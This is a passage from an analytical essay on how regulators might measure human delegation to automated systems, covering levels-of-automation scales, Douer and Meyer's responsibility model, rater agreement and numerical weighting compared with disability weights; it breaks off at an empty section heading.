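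The designer breaks the task into steps and lists the abilities each step requires. She then considers who could perform each step and who could help. A colour shows whether the performer can do the step reliably alone, can do it but sometimes fails, needs help, or cannot do it at all. Another colour shows whether the helper would speed up the work, make it more reliable, be indispensable, or be of no use. The designer uses these ratings to work out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct in the other's work.

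Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich use the example of a walking robot that plans its footsteps. The table below illustrates the reasoning in simplified form, with invented ratings for a robot crossing rubble while a person watches from a distance.

| Step | The robot by itself | How the person can help | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the ground | Reliable | No useful help | Nothing extra |
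| Judge which surfaces will hold | Sometimes wrong | Recognises loose bricks | A picture of the ground that the person can mark |
| Choose the footsteps | Usually right | Moves a badly placed step | A display of the planned steps before the robot walks |
| Walk | Reliable on firm ground | Stops the robot if it slips | A stop button and a live view |

On the ten-level scale, a robot that plans its steps and waits for a person's approval is at level 5. The table shows that this approval is useful because the person can recognise loose bricks, which helps only if the robot shows her where it intends to step. If the designer removed the display and kept the approval button, the robot would stay at level 5, but the person would be approving steps she could not see.

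The analysis yields no single number because its entries describe different kinds of thing. "Sometimes wrong" describes reliability, "moves a badly placed step" describes possible help, and a live view is a piece of equipment. Counting the coloured cells would not help either, because a robot with many links to its operator might be one she directs closely or one that often gets into trouble. By design, the map also leaves several arrangements open. The robot may choose its own steps on a flat floor and follow the person's on rubble, and may switch between the two within a minute.

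A regulator could still use such a map as a checklist, requiring a bank to show what an officer sees and how she can intervene at every point where she is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. That would address nominal approval more directly than any level could, but it would not show whether the country delegated more this year than last.

Critics who want to drop the levels disagree about what should replace them. Shneiderman, for example, rejects part of the thinking behind the method of Johnson and his co-authors. They want machines to be something like teammates, whereas he insists that computers are tools that people operate.

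### Measuring the person's share of the result

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) does quantify how much of what a person and a machine do together is due to the person alone. Douer and Meyer call this share causal responsibility. It differs from a person's official duties and from legal or moral blame. For example, a loan officer may be legally answerable for a loan to which she contributed nothing.

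The model uses information theory, the mathematics of how much one learns from a message. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain a result is before one knows it. If X can take several values x, each with probability p(x), the entropy of X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a bank approves 90 per cent of its applicants, the entropy of its decisions is only 0.47 bits, because "approved" is a good guess. If it approves everybody, the entropy is zero.

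Now let Y be the software's recommendation and X the officer's decision. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about her decision that remains once one knows the recommendation. If she always follows the software, none remains. When the officer has the final say, Douer and Meyer define her responsibility as

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. The result is 0 if the recommendation completely determines her decision, and 1 if her decision has no connection with it.

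Suppose the bank handles 1,000 applications as follows.

| | Officer approves | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends approval | 450 | 50 |
| Software recommends rejection | 50 | 450 |

The officer approves half of the applications and the software recommends approval for half, so H(X) and H(Y) are each 1 bit. The four cells have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, which gives H(X,Y) = 1.47 bits. Her responsibility is (1.47 − 1) / 1 = 0.47.

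This is much more than the 10 per cent of cases in which she overrules the software, because entropy isn't proportional to frequency, and even occasional disagreement makes her decisions noticeably harder to predict. If she overruled the software in only 1 per cent of cases of each kind, her responsibility would be 0.08. She is at level 4 throughout, since the level depends on her authority, and the software suggests while she decides. The formula measures how hard her decisions are to predict from the software's suggestions.

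Two different levels can also give a person the same responsibility. Douer and Meyer consider a weapon that fires only if a person authorises it (roughly level 5) and one that fires unless a person stops it (roughly level 6). If the person judges every target the same way in both cases and has enough time, her responsibility is identical. The assumption about time is a large one, since the danger of a veto is that the time to use it may run out.

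### What the experiments found

The model predicts that a person's share depends heavily on how good she is at the task compared with the machine. In Douer and Meyer's calculations for a weapon system, a rational person relies on the machine so much that her share falls below 20 per cent once it is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects. Her share rises again if the machine's designers have very different priorities from hers, because she then has reason to distrust its advice.

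Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on students acting as quality inspectors. The students saw rectangles on a screen and had to decide whether each came from a batch of sound items, which were shorter on average, or defective ones, which were longer. A red or green light showed an automatic system's classification, but the student always made the final choice. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a sound item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

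The first experiment had 60 participants. Half saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, which made these participants less accurate. Everyone worked with two systems, one that classified 69 per cent of items correctly and one that classified 87 per cent correctly. A second experiment, with 30 participants who all saw the hard rectangles, added an overcautious system that gave a red light for almost every defective item but also for 65 per cent of the sound ones.

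| Participants | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate but overcautious | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, but a correlation can be this high even when some predictions are far off. In both experiments, less accurate participants with an accurate system had more than three times their predicted share. They overestimated themselves and ignored good advice, and they would have done better by copying the light.

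That result is a reason for caution about using the measure as a target. The participants who exceeded their predicted share by the most did so by making avoidable mistakes, and they would have met a requirement for a human share of at least 40 per cent.

The experiments make a better case against rules that depend only on whether a person takes part. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely on automated processing". Douer and Meyer expect institutions to respond by adding people who rely largely on the system's output. The officer with a responsibility of 0.08 would fit that description, although she has full authority to disagree with the system.

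### Could a regulator get the data?

For a simple recommendation, the regulator needs only the four numbers in the bank's table. Many banks probably keep records of both the recommendation and the final decision, and a regulator could require all banks to do so. These records would be harder to dispute than a self-assigned level. Douer and Meyer name regulators among the possible users of the model.

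Most software does more than recommend yes or no, so the general formula includes everything the machine contributes, including the information it gathers and its analysis. Suppose the officer ignores the recommendation but follows a credit score that the same software displays. If the regulator's table contains only the recommendation, her decisions will look independent when they are not. Adding the score fixes this but requires more data. With twenty bands of credit score and two possible recommendations, 1,000 loans would average only 25 per group. Small groups tend to make her decisions look more predictable than they are, which lowers her measured share.

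The model also assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently over time, but officers learn and vendors update their software. In their experiments, Douer and Meyer excluded the first 50 trials with each system to account for learning. For real systems, they suggest measuring over stable periods and checking how much the result changes under different assumptions. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a demonstration of the model, calls its analysis an initial step towards use in real life.

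Predicting the share before a bank installs the software would be harder still. The regulator would have to know how accurate the officer and the software each are. For loans, that information is incomplete because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Entropy can't be applied to a single decision, because one decision has no distribution. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures for inquiries after something has gone wrong. The first compares what the person should have believed from all the information she had with what she would have believed from the machine's information alone and from her own alone. The closer the first belief is to the one based on the machine's information, the smaller her share of responsibility. The second measure rates how reasonable her action was,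 given what she knew. They put the human contribution at zero if the machine acted entirely by itself, as in emergency braking. This approach would therefore count emergency braking as complete delegation, although SAE's scale leaves it out.

Even with perfect records, the share can mislead. An officer who studies every file and independently reaches the same answer as the software scores 0, as does one who never opens a file, because the model measures only what the person adds to the machine's contribution. An officer who overrules the software at random in 10 per cent of cases scores 0.47, the same as one who overrules it equally often for good reasons. If a tax depended on the score, a bank could lower its bill by telling staff to overrule the software occasionally.

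A regulator could nevertheless try using 1 − Resp as the weight in the delegation formula. Douer and Meyer do not propose this, but the weight would then be calculated from records instead of chosen by judgement for each level. The bank in the example would have a weight of 0.53.

The result would depend on how the regulator groups the decisions. Suppose the software recommends approval for half of 500 car loans and half of 500 mortgages, but an officer approves all the car loans and rejects all the mortgages regardless. Her 1,000 decisions together have an entropy of 1 bit and are independent of the software's recommendations, so her responsibility is 1. If the regulator measures each kind of loan separately, there is only one outcome per group, so H(X) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

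## Can any two systems be put in order?

A regulator that uses levels as thresholds or weights needs them to be in order. A rule for "level 6 and above" assumes that every system at level 7 is more automated than every system at level 5. The weighted quantity D assumes the same, because its weights must never fall as the level rises. Johnson and colleagues doubt that the ten levels are in order, and Shneiderman gives one reason for doubt by putting automation and human control on separate axes. If "more automated" means several things at once, there may be no way to order two systems, whatever weights the regulator chooses.

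### Four questions in one scale

The 2000 version of the ten-level scale combines four things: how many options the machine offers, who starts the action, whether the person can stop it beforehand, and whether the person hears about it afterwards.

| Levels | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The options the machine offers: none, all, a few, one |
| 4 to 5 | Who carries out the action |
| 5 to 6 | Whether the machine waits for approval or only for a veto |
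| 6 to 7 | Whether the person can stop the action beforehand |
| 7 to 10 | What the person hears afterwards: a report every time, on request, if the machine decides to send one, or none |

The order is not guaranteed to hold, because a designer can vary the answers separately. A machine that offers fewer options may still need more permission or report more. It can offer all the options, a few or one. The person can carry out the action, or the machine can do so after approval, after a chance to veto, or at once. The machine can report always, on request or at its own discretion. That makes 36 combinations (3 × 4 × 3), but the scale has only ten levels. Some of the combinations make little sense, but others describe ordinary products.

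For example, one loan program shows the officer three offers and sends the contract for the one she clicks. A second program suggests one offer, and if she agrees, she sends the contract herself, which puts it at level 4. The first program is at level 3 judged by the number of options, but at level 5 judged by who sends the contract. Grading each stage separately captures the difference, but the first program is then less automated at selecting an action and more automated at carrying it out, so the grades don't place either program above the other overall.

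The order of levels 7 to 10 depends on whether the officer can still cancel a bad contract when she gets a report. If she can, fewer reports arguably mean less human influence, so the levels are in order. If the contract binds the bank as soon as it goes out, she has no more power over that loan at level 7 than at level 9, although she may learn something for the next one.

Some newer scales mix the same questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares scales from several fields. At the fourth level of one of them, the AI acts first and then informs the human. That level combines the human's loss of prior control with the AI's duty to report, so an AI that acts without reporting doesn't fit it.

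Scales for AI agents can put the same two systems in opposite orders. Lassiter and Bent collect some scales that grade the tasks an agent can do and others that grade the role of the agent or its user. On one of the task scales, a system that can do a single task is at level 1, and one that can do a range of tasks is at level 2. A program that deletes spam without supervision does a single task, so it ranks below an office assistant that can do many tasks but takes each step only when its user tells it to. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the spam program is at level 5, because its user only observes, and the assistant is at level 1, because its user directs all the work.

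### A comparison without an answer

Wickens and his colleagues avoid some of these problems by grading each stage separately and claiming an order only where their three postulates provide one. They distinguish four kinds of comparison, and the table illustrates each with hospital software that automates a single stage.

| What differs | System A | System B | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | Lists several possible diagnoses | Gives one diagnosis | B |
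| Stage only | Gives one diagnosis | Gives one treatment | B |
| Both, in the same direction | Lists several possible diagnoses | Gives one treatment | B |
| Both, in opposite directions | Gives one diagnosis | Lists several treatments | No answer |

In the last row, system A has a high level at an early stage and system B has a low level at a late one. At one hospital, system A reads the test results and names a disease, and the doctor chooses the treatment unaided. At another, the doctor makes the diagnosis herself, and system B lists three treatments for her to choose from. If system A names the wrong disease, the first doctor will probably choose the wrong treatment, even though the choice is entirely hers. The second doctor understands the illness but may never think of a fourth treatment. It isn't clear which doctor has delegated more.

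The postulates can't settle which hospital is more automated. Suppose a low level earns 1 point and a high level earns 2, and each point at the selection stage counts k times as much as a point at the analysis stage. The first hospital then scores 2 and the second scores k. The postulates require only that k be greater than 1, since a later stage counts for more. If k is 1.5, the first hospital is more automated, and if k is 3, the second is. Finding k would require putting stages and levels on a common interval or ratio scale, and Wickens and his colleagues doubted that anyone had done this or could.

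Such conflicts are common among the possible profiles. With four stages and three levels at each (manual, low and high), there are 81 profiles and 3,240 pairs of different profiles. Dominance ranks 1,215 of the pairs, or 37.5 per cent. On a generous reading of the second postulate, swapping the levels of two stages so that the higher one comes later always counts as an increase, which brings the total to 2,226 pairs, or 69 per cent. The other 31 per cent have no order. The share among products on the market could be much lower or higher, because real systems are not a random draw from the 81 profiles.

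### One label for an e-mail filter

A profile also assumes that a system has one level at each stage. Christopher Miller, another researcher who replied to Kaber, disputed this with the example of a common automated e-mail filter. According to the abstract on ScienceGate's *continuous analog* page, he argued that a single level misrepresents what the filter does and how it interacts with users, even if each stage of each component has its own level.

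An email filter, for example, might delete a message containing a known virus without telling anyone, move suspected spam to a folder where the user can look for it, and leave a message from a strange sender in the inbox with a warning. All three cases involve assessing a message and deciding what happens to it, so the differences lie within the same stages. The deletion would be near the top of the ten levels, while the warning leaves the decision to the user.

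Labelling the whole filter by its highest level would make it look as if it deleted everything. Labelling it by its average would make its level depend on the mail it received, so the level would rise in a week with many viruses even if nobody had changed a setting. A regulator could instead grade how the filter handles each message. Each message would then have a fairly clear level, but the filter as a whole still wouldn't. A rival filter that moved both viruses and spam to a folder would be less automated for viruses and equally automated for spam. One that silently deleted spam but only warned about viruses would be more automated than the first filter for spam and less automated for viruses, so the two couldn't be ranked overall.

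Miller accepted that dividing a continuous range into a few blocks is useful if it removes details that distract from an underlying pattern. But he thought researchers did not yet know enough about people and automation to tell which details they could safely remove. He agreed with Kaber that the field needs better models, but wanted them developed before the levels.

### Cockpits, power stations and operating theatres

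Airlines ran into a similar problem when they wrote rules for their pilots. A working group that studied how crews use automation for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, found wide differences between airlines, even those flying the same type of aircraft. Some let pilots use whatever they thought appropriate, and others required the highest level possible in the circumstances. The group's 2013 *OUFPMS Report* says that several airlines had started with a rigid hierarchy of levels. After trying it in training and in service, several concluded that it assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist".

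The autopilot flies the aircraft, the flight director shows the pilot where to steer, the autothrottle controls the engines, and the flight management system follows a programmed route. Pilots can switch these on in different combinations. One crew might steer by hand with the autothrottle on, and another might use the autopilot and set the engine power by hand. Each crew has automated something that the other does manually. The airlines therefore rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination, without defining that combination as a level.

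The difference matters when something goes wrong. Some airlines told pilots who were confused by the automation to turn it all off and fly manually. The working group thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft it could be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic engine control on. A pilot instructed to "go down a level" wouldn't know which of the two to switch off.

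This finding rests mainly on interviews, and the group didn't say how many airlines had reached the conclusion. It concerned instructions to pilots, not measurement, but the explanation applies to measurement too, since a regulator comparing the two crews would have the same difficulty as an airline.

Jamieson and Skraaning report a similar difficulty in process plants, such as power stations and refineries. Such a plant combines safety protections, controllers, scripts and larger programs, and they call assigning a combination of these to an ordinal level "a speculative endeavour". They consider using several hierarchies instead, one for each stage or function of the system, but worry that researchers would then describe every plant as a unique case and have no general predictions to offer designers.

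Engineers can still order degrees of automation for one well-defined task. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, divided control-room operators' work into steps of diagnosis and action and derived a set of degrees of automation from them. They compared several degrees in a simulation of controlling the steam and water in a steam generator. The seventh and eighth, "consensual operation" and "high automation", gave the best combined results. This answers part of the objection about plants, but the seventh degree for the steam generator has no established relation to any degree of automation elsewhere in the plant.

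Automation in surgery is graded both by a profile of several functions and on a single scale. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, that grades medical equipment on four functions: generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. A later scale for surgical robots simplifies this to six levels, from no autonomy to full autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a single scale of this kind to sort all the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. One scale can evidently cover a whole class of products if they do related work, although a robot that plans a cut for the surgeon to make may have a very different profile from one that makes a cut the surgeon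 has planned.

### How far raters agree

If "more automated" had one clear meaning, people who rated the same system independently should usually give it the same level. Researchers often measure such agreement with kappa, which is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Weighted kappa counts nearby ratings as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but allows more than two raters.

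*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) provides one test with an AI agent. The researchers watched 20 professionals spend half an hour on a data-science task with the same coding agent. Two of the researchers then independently rated how much each person had delegated, using the prompts, the screen recordings and what the participants said as they worked. Their five-level scale ran from an agent that handles the task alone to one that needs constant human involvement. The two raters chose the same level in 50 per cent of sessions and never differed by more than one level, for a weighted kappa of 0.65.

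A legal threshold falls between two adjacent levels, so a disagreement of one level can change which side of it a system is on. If two inspectors disagreed this often about systems near the threshold, many firms' duties would depend on which inspector they got.

The same two-rater method worked better for narrower questions. When Ma and colleagues coded what participants did in each of four phases of the work, such as planning and reviewing, the raters agreed on 91 per cent of 80 decisions. The two exercises also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that people can agree on what happened and still disagree about the overall level of delegation.

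Agreement was also moderate in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), in which 52 AI experts rated tasks from American jobs, with at least two experts per task. Alpha was 0.51 for the level of human involvement they considered feasible and 0.54 for how far current AI could automate the task, even though the researchers added reviews to keep each task's ratings close together. The experts were judging what AI could do in a job, which is harder to observe than a recorded session.

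Coders can agree much more closely when they follow fixed rules. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work, and sorted the written answers into five levels. A coder following their rules checks for particular features in a set order and stops at the first match. An answer that requires a person's approval, for instance, gets the approval level even if it also describes the AI acting. Three language models applied the rules, and two researchers recoded the answers in a random sample of 67 sets. The researchers' kappa was 0.94, and alpha for both researchers and the models together was 0.93. About 8 per cent of the answers still fell between two levels.

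The raters in this study graded short texts about acceptable autonomy, not working systems. They agreed partly because the rules specified which feature takes priority when an answer contains several. A regulator could write similar rules and probably get consistent ratings, but this wouldn't show that approval matters more than, say, the number of options, because the regulator would have chosen the ranking when writing the rules.

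Surveys of real agents have not always included a test like this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records 45 pieces of information about each agent, including its autonomy level. Seven of its authors divided this work by expertise, which doesn't show whether two of them would give the same agent the same level. They invited the developers to comment, and only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments. In Wickens and his colleagues' pooled analysis, one author assigned the ranks and two others checked them, which is less demanding than rating the experiments independently.

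A regulator needs a study in which several people who didn't design the scale rate the same working agents from different industries. Feng and colleagues suggest a procedure that could supply the evidence. Someone runs an agent on a task without help, adds user involvement until it succeeds, and logs what the user had to do. The raters then assign a level from the log. They could also inspect the agent's code, as in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, which scores features such as the available actions, human involvement and logging separately. Inspection is cheaper and safer, but Feng and colleagues note that it doesn't show how the agent and its user interact.

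The raters should choose an overall level and also answer each of the four questions about options, starting, stopping and reporting. They should also compare agents in pairs, including pairs in which one has a high level at an early stage and the other a low level at a late one. If they agreed on the separate answers but not on the overall level, the problem would be in how the answers were combined. If they disagreed even on whether a person could stop the agent, they would need better evidence about the agent before any scale could help.

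### Comparing firms and industries

Defenders of the ranking can reply that most comparisons people make are between systems that can be ranked. Wickens and his colleagues found no conflict between level and stage in any of the 18 experiments they included, and whenever the researchers in those experiments described a setting as "more automation", the postulates also ranked that setting higher. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wickens and his colleagues included only experiments whose settings the postulates could rank. Experimenters also tend to create a higher setting by adding something to a lower one, as in the test with the robotic arm.

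Firms often do the same when they upgrade their software. A regulator can therefore follow many upgrades within one firm and compare products that do the same job. But an upgrade can also increase delegation in one respect and reduce it in another, for example if a bank's new software replaces several credit indicators with one verdict while the bank returns the final signature to its officers.

Comparing whole industries is much harder. Suppose banks use software to collect the records, compute a score and suggest terms, while people decide on every loan and send the contracts. In warehouses, people inspect the goods and decide where each item goes, and machines carry it there. Banks have higher levels of automation in the first three stages and warehouses in the fourth, so the postulates do not rank them. The regulator could compare tasks that both industries share, such as payroll, but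 the result would cover only those tasks.

Choudhuri and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem, since developers' tasks range from testing code to mentoring colleagues. They chose a single scale over the four-stage model because a single scale gives each task one level, so different tasks can be compared. Their scale is based only on who decides and who acts. The warehouses would probably rank above the banks on such a scale, because the warehouses' machines act and the banks' software only advises.

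A regulator worried about software shaping people's judgement might object that the loan officers depend on a machine for nearly everything they know about the customer. To rank the industries, the government would have to specify what it is comparing, such as who makes the final decision, and the ranking would apply only to that comparison.

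## Can levels carry numerical weights?

A government could avoid comparing banks with warehouses by measuring only one kind of decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Everyone might accept the order of the ten levels for that decision, but the government would still need a number for each level to work out which of two lenders delegates more. The weighted delegation quantity D averages these numbers over a firm's decisions, so it depends on how they are chosen.

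Firm A makes half its loan decisions at level 2, where software lists the options, and half at level 8, where software acts and reports only if someone asks. Firm B makes all its decisions at level 6, where software acts unless someone vetoes the action in time. The simplest weights, w(L) = (L − 1)/9, rise in equal steps from 0 at level 1 to 1 at level 10. Squaring or cubing these weights keeps the ends at 0 and 1 but makes the upper steps larger than the lower ones.

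| Weights | Level 2 | Level 6 | Level 8 | D for firm A | D for firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (L − 1)/9 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| The same, squared | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| The same, cubed | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Firm B delegates more with equal steps, the firms tie with squared weights, and Firm A delegates more with cubed weights. All three sets of weights preserve the order of the levels, so we can't tell from the order alone which result is right.

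Firm A's D is the average of w(2) and w(8), and firm B's is w(6). B therefore scores higher whenever w(6) − w(2) is larger than w(8) − w(6), meaning that the step from level 2 to level 6 hands over more than the step from level 6 to level 8. Between levels 2 and 6, the loan officer stops choosing the offer and sending the contract, and keeps only a veto. Between levels 6 and 8, she loses the veto and hears about the loan only if she asks. Someone who thinks the veto is what keeps a person in charge will say that A delegates more, while someone who thinks officers rarely use a veto will probably say B does. The level descriptions don't determine which step is larger, so whoever sets the weights has to make that judgement.

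### What survives without weights

A regulator can report the share of decisions at or above a stated level without any weights. Half of firm A's decisions, for example, are at level 7 or above. Because this share comes from counting decisions, a rule can meaningfully cap it at 25 per cent. But the comparison between the two firms changes with the level chosen as the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Firm A | Firm B |
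|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or above | 100% | 100% |
| Levels 3, 4, 5 or 6 or above | 50% | 100% |
| Levels 7 or 8 or above | 50% | 0% |
| Levels 9 or 10 or above | 0% | 0% |

Sometimes one firm's share is at least as high as another's at every cut-off. In that case its D is at least as high whatever the weights, as long as they never fall as the level rises. Call the firms X and Y, and let S(k) be the share of a firm's decisions at level k or above. The proof takes four steps:

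1. Let d(k) = w(k) − w(k − 1) be the rise in weight on reaching level k. Since the weights never fall, d(k) is never negative.
2. The weight of a decision at level L is the starting weight plus every rise up to that level: w(L) = w(1) + d(2) + … + d(L).
3. When one averages over all of a firm's decisions, the rise d(k) counts once for each decision at level k or above, which is a share S(k) of them. So D = w(1) + d(2)·S(2) + … + d(10)·S(10).
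4. Subtracting Y's D from X's cancels w(1) and leaves the sum of d(k) × [X's share − Y's share] over all the cut-offs. Neither factor is ever negative, so the sum isn't either.

The reverse also holds. If Y has the higher share at any cut-off, a regulator can set the weights to 0 below that cut-off and 1 from there upwards. D then equals the share at or above the cut-off, so Y scores higher. When X's share is at least as high as Y's at every cut-off, economists say that X has first-order stochastic dominance over Y. They use this condition to compare income distributions without deciding how much an extra dollar is worth to a rich or a poor person.

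Firms A and B fail the test because B has the larger share at level 5 or above (100 per cent against 50), while A has the larger share at level 7 or above (50 per cent against 0). More data on their loans would not change this result.

The test is more useful for following one firm over time. A firm passes automatically if some decisions move up and none move down, but it can also pass when some move down. Suppose a lender makes half its decisions on car loans at level 2 and half on mortgages at level 6. A year later, its car loans are at level 7 and its mortgages at level 5. Its share has risen or stayed the same at every cut-off, so D can't have fallen under any weights. This assumes that a car loan counts as much as a mortgage, which a regulator might not accept.

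Regulators who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on their general shape, and this settles more cases. If the steps in weight never grow towards the top of the scale, the four steps from level 2 to level 6 add at least as much weight as the two from 6 to 8, so B never scores below A. If the steps never shrink, either could score higher, since equal steps favour B and cubed weights favour A.

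The third step of the proof also shows that when the weights run from 0 to 1, D is an average of the shares at the different cut-offs, and the weights determine how much each cut-off counts. The bank that scored 1, 0.4 and 0.1 with thresholds at levels 2, 6 and 7 had a graded score of 0.46 (0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1). Different weights could have put its score anywhere from 0.1 to 1.

### How epidemiologists put numbers on illness

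Health researchers have spent three decades assigning numbers to ranked states of health. The Global Burden of Disease studies compare the harm from different diseases in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Someone who dies early loses the years she would otherwise have lived. For people living with an illness, the researchers multiply the number of people by a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death. The sum of these products across illnesses has the same form as the top line of D, with people in place of decisions and illnesses in place of levels.

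A panel of public health specialists originally assigned weights to six broad classes of disability, according to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026). A 1996 revision used a small group of health professionals and a method called the person trade-off, which asks, for example, how extending the lives of healthy people compares with extending the lives of people with a given disability. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (2026) adds that these professionals came mostly from rich countries, judged 22 conditions this way and placed the rest by analogy. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* calls the resulting weights arbitrary and says that people soon noticed apparent inconsistencies.

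A regulator could get weights for the ten levels in the same way, by having a dozen specialists meet for a week. This would be quick and cheap, but a firm facing a large tax bill would ask why those particular specialists should set the weights.

In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) instead surveyed the public, with 13,902 people in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 more online. Each question briefly described two imaginary people with different conditions, in non-medical language, and asked which one was healthier, so respondents didn't have to give a number.

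The numbers came from how often people disagreed about which of two people was healthier. When two conditions are about equally bad, people should split evenly, and when one is far worse, nearly everyone should agree. Probit regression, a statistical model, gave each condition a position on a line and derived the distance between two conditions from the share of people who chose one over the other. A 50–50 split means a distance of zero. If 69 per cent choose the same person, the distance is half a unit, at 84 per cent it is one unit, and at 98 per cent it is about two.

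A line like this has distances but no natural zero, so it is only an interval scale. To turn it into weights, Salomon and colleagues needed to know how the conditions compare with full health and with death, so they asked some online respondents to compare health programmes. If someone thinks that preventing 1,000 deaths does as much good as sparing 5,000 people a lifelong condition, she is implicitly giving that condition a weight of 0.2. The researchers used such answers on 30 conditions to place all 220 on the scale from 0 to 1. They also assumed a particular S-shaped curve for the conversion, so equal distances on the line don't become equal differences in weight. Choosing that curve is like choosing whether to square or cube the weights of firms A and B, except that the researchers had survey answers to guide them.

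The results ranged from below 0.01 for mild anaemia to 0.76 for acute schizophrenia. The rankings were fairly consistent across countries. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except Bangladesh's, which correlated at 0.75. This consistency is encouraging for anyone who wants to assign numerical weights to levels of automation, because critics had expected judgments of illness to vary widely between such different societies.

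### What went wrong with the weights

Some of the published weights are hard to believe. The weight for losing both arms, with treatment, was 0.044, while the weight for losing one arm was 0.130. The difference may arise because losing one arm had a single description covering people with and without treatment, while losing both arms had a separate description for each group. The next version of the study also used separate descriptions for losing one arm.

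That version was a test of how much the wording matters. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, rewrote 30 descriptions and surveyed another 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Adding social isolation to the description of complete hearing loss raised its weight from 0.033 to 0.215, so the measured burden of complete deafness would rise more than sixfold even with no change in anyone's hearing. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296. Other changes made little difference, including whether respondents imagined a condition lasting a week or a lifetime.

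The wording of an automation level's description can also affect the weight people give it. At level 8, the computer "informs the human only on request". A survey could also say, accurately, that the loan officer won't find out about a bad loan unless she thinks to ask. The second wording would probably get a higher weight, so a trade association and a consumer group would prefer different wordings.

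The comparison with death also caused trouble. In the European surveys, the questions about health programmes did not produce valid answers, so Salomon and colleagues reused the answers from the earlier study. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* tried a different statistical method for placing the results between 0 and 1, and *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) used a similar one. People seem to find it much easier to say which of two people is healthier than to say how many illnesses equal a death. A regulator who asked how many vetoed loans equal one fully automatic loan might get similarly poor answers.

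Turner and colleagues explain that researchers also changed what the weights measure, from a loss of well-being in general in the original studies to only a loss of health since the 2010 study. A blind person in a city with good public transport and one in a remote village may have the same loss of health but very different lives, and critics have complained that the weight for blindness is too low. "More delegated" could similarly mean that a machine does more of the work, that a person has less power to stop it, or that more could go wrong. Researchers would have to choose one of these meanings for a survey, and each would probably give different weights.

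The choice of respondents also matters. Salomon and colleagues note that patients know their own condition best but may adapt to it and so understate the loss. Loan officers who have worked for years with software that acts by itself may likewise no longer mind it. In *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) repeated the paired comparisons in a poor community in Cape Town. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap* reports that the local weights differed significantly from the universal ones.

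The best argument for a universal set of weights is that it allows comparison. If every country used its own weights, a difference in disease burden could come from the weights or from the diseases. A regulator has the same reason to publish one set of weights for all firms and keep it fixed. D would then be reproducible, and a year-to-year rise in one firm's D would come from a change in its decisions. But the order of firms A and B would still depend on which set the regulator had published.

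### Why the same survey might fail for levels

Paired comparisons depend on people disagreeing, and people may agree too much about the levels. At level 7 the computer must report what it did, and at level 8 it reports only on request. Almost everyone will say level 8 is more automated, because that follows from the definitions. If 999 people out of 1,000 say so, the model puts the two levels about three units apart, a large distance for a difference the customer would never notice. If everyone says so, the model gives no finite distance.

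The model here measures how easily people can tell two things apart, which may not match how far apart they are. Everyone agrees that $101 is more than $100, even though the amounts are close. The method works better for illnesses because migraine and deafness differ in so many ways that people have to weigh one kind of loss against another.

A survey could avoid this problem by asking people to compare realistic cases, such as a mortgage that a bank issues unless an officer objects within two days and a credit-card limit that software changes without telling anyone. People would disagree about those cases. But the resulting weights would also reflect each case's stakes and deadlines, and a regulator would need a way to separate out the level's effect.

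### Testing whether the steps have a size

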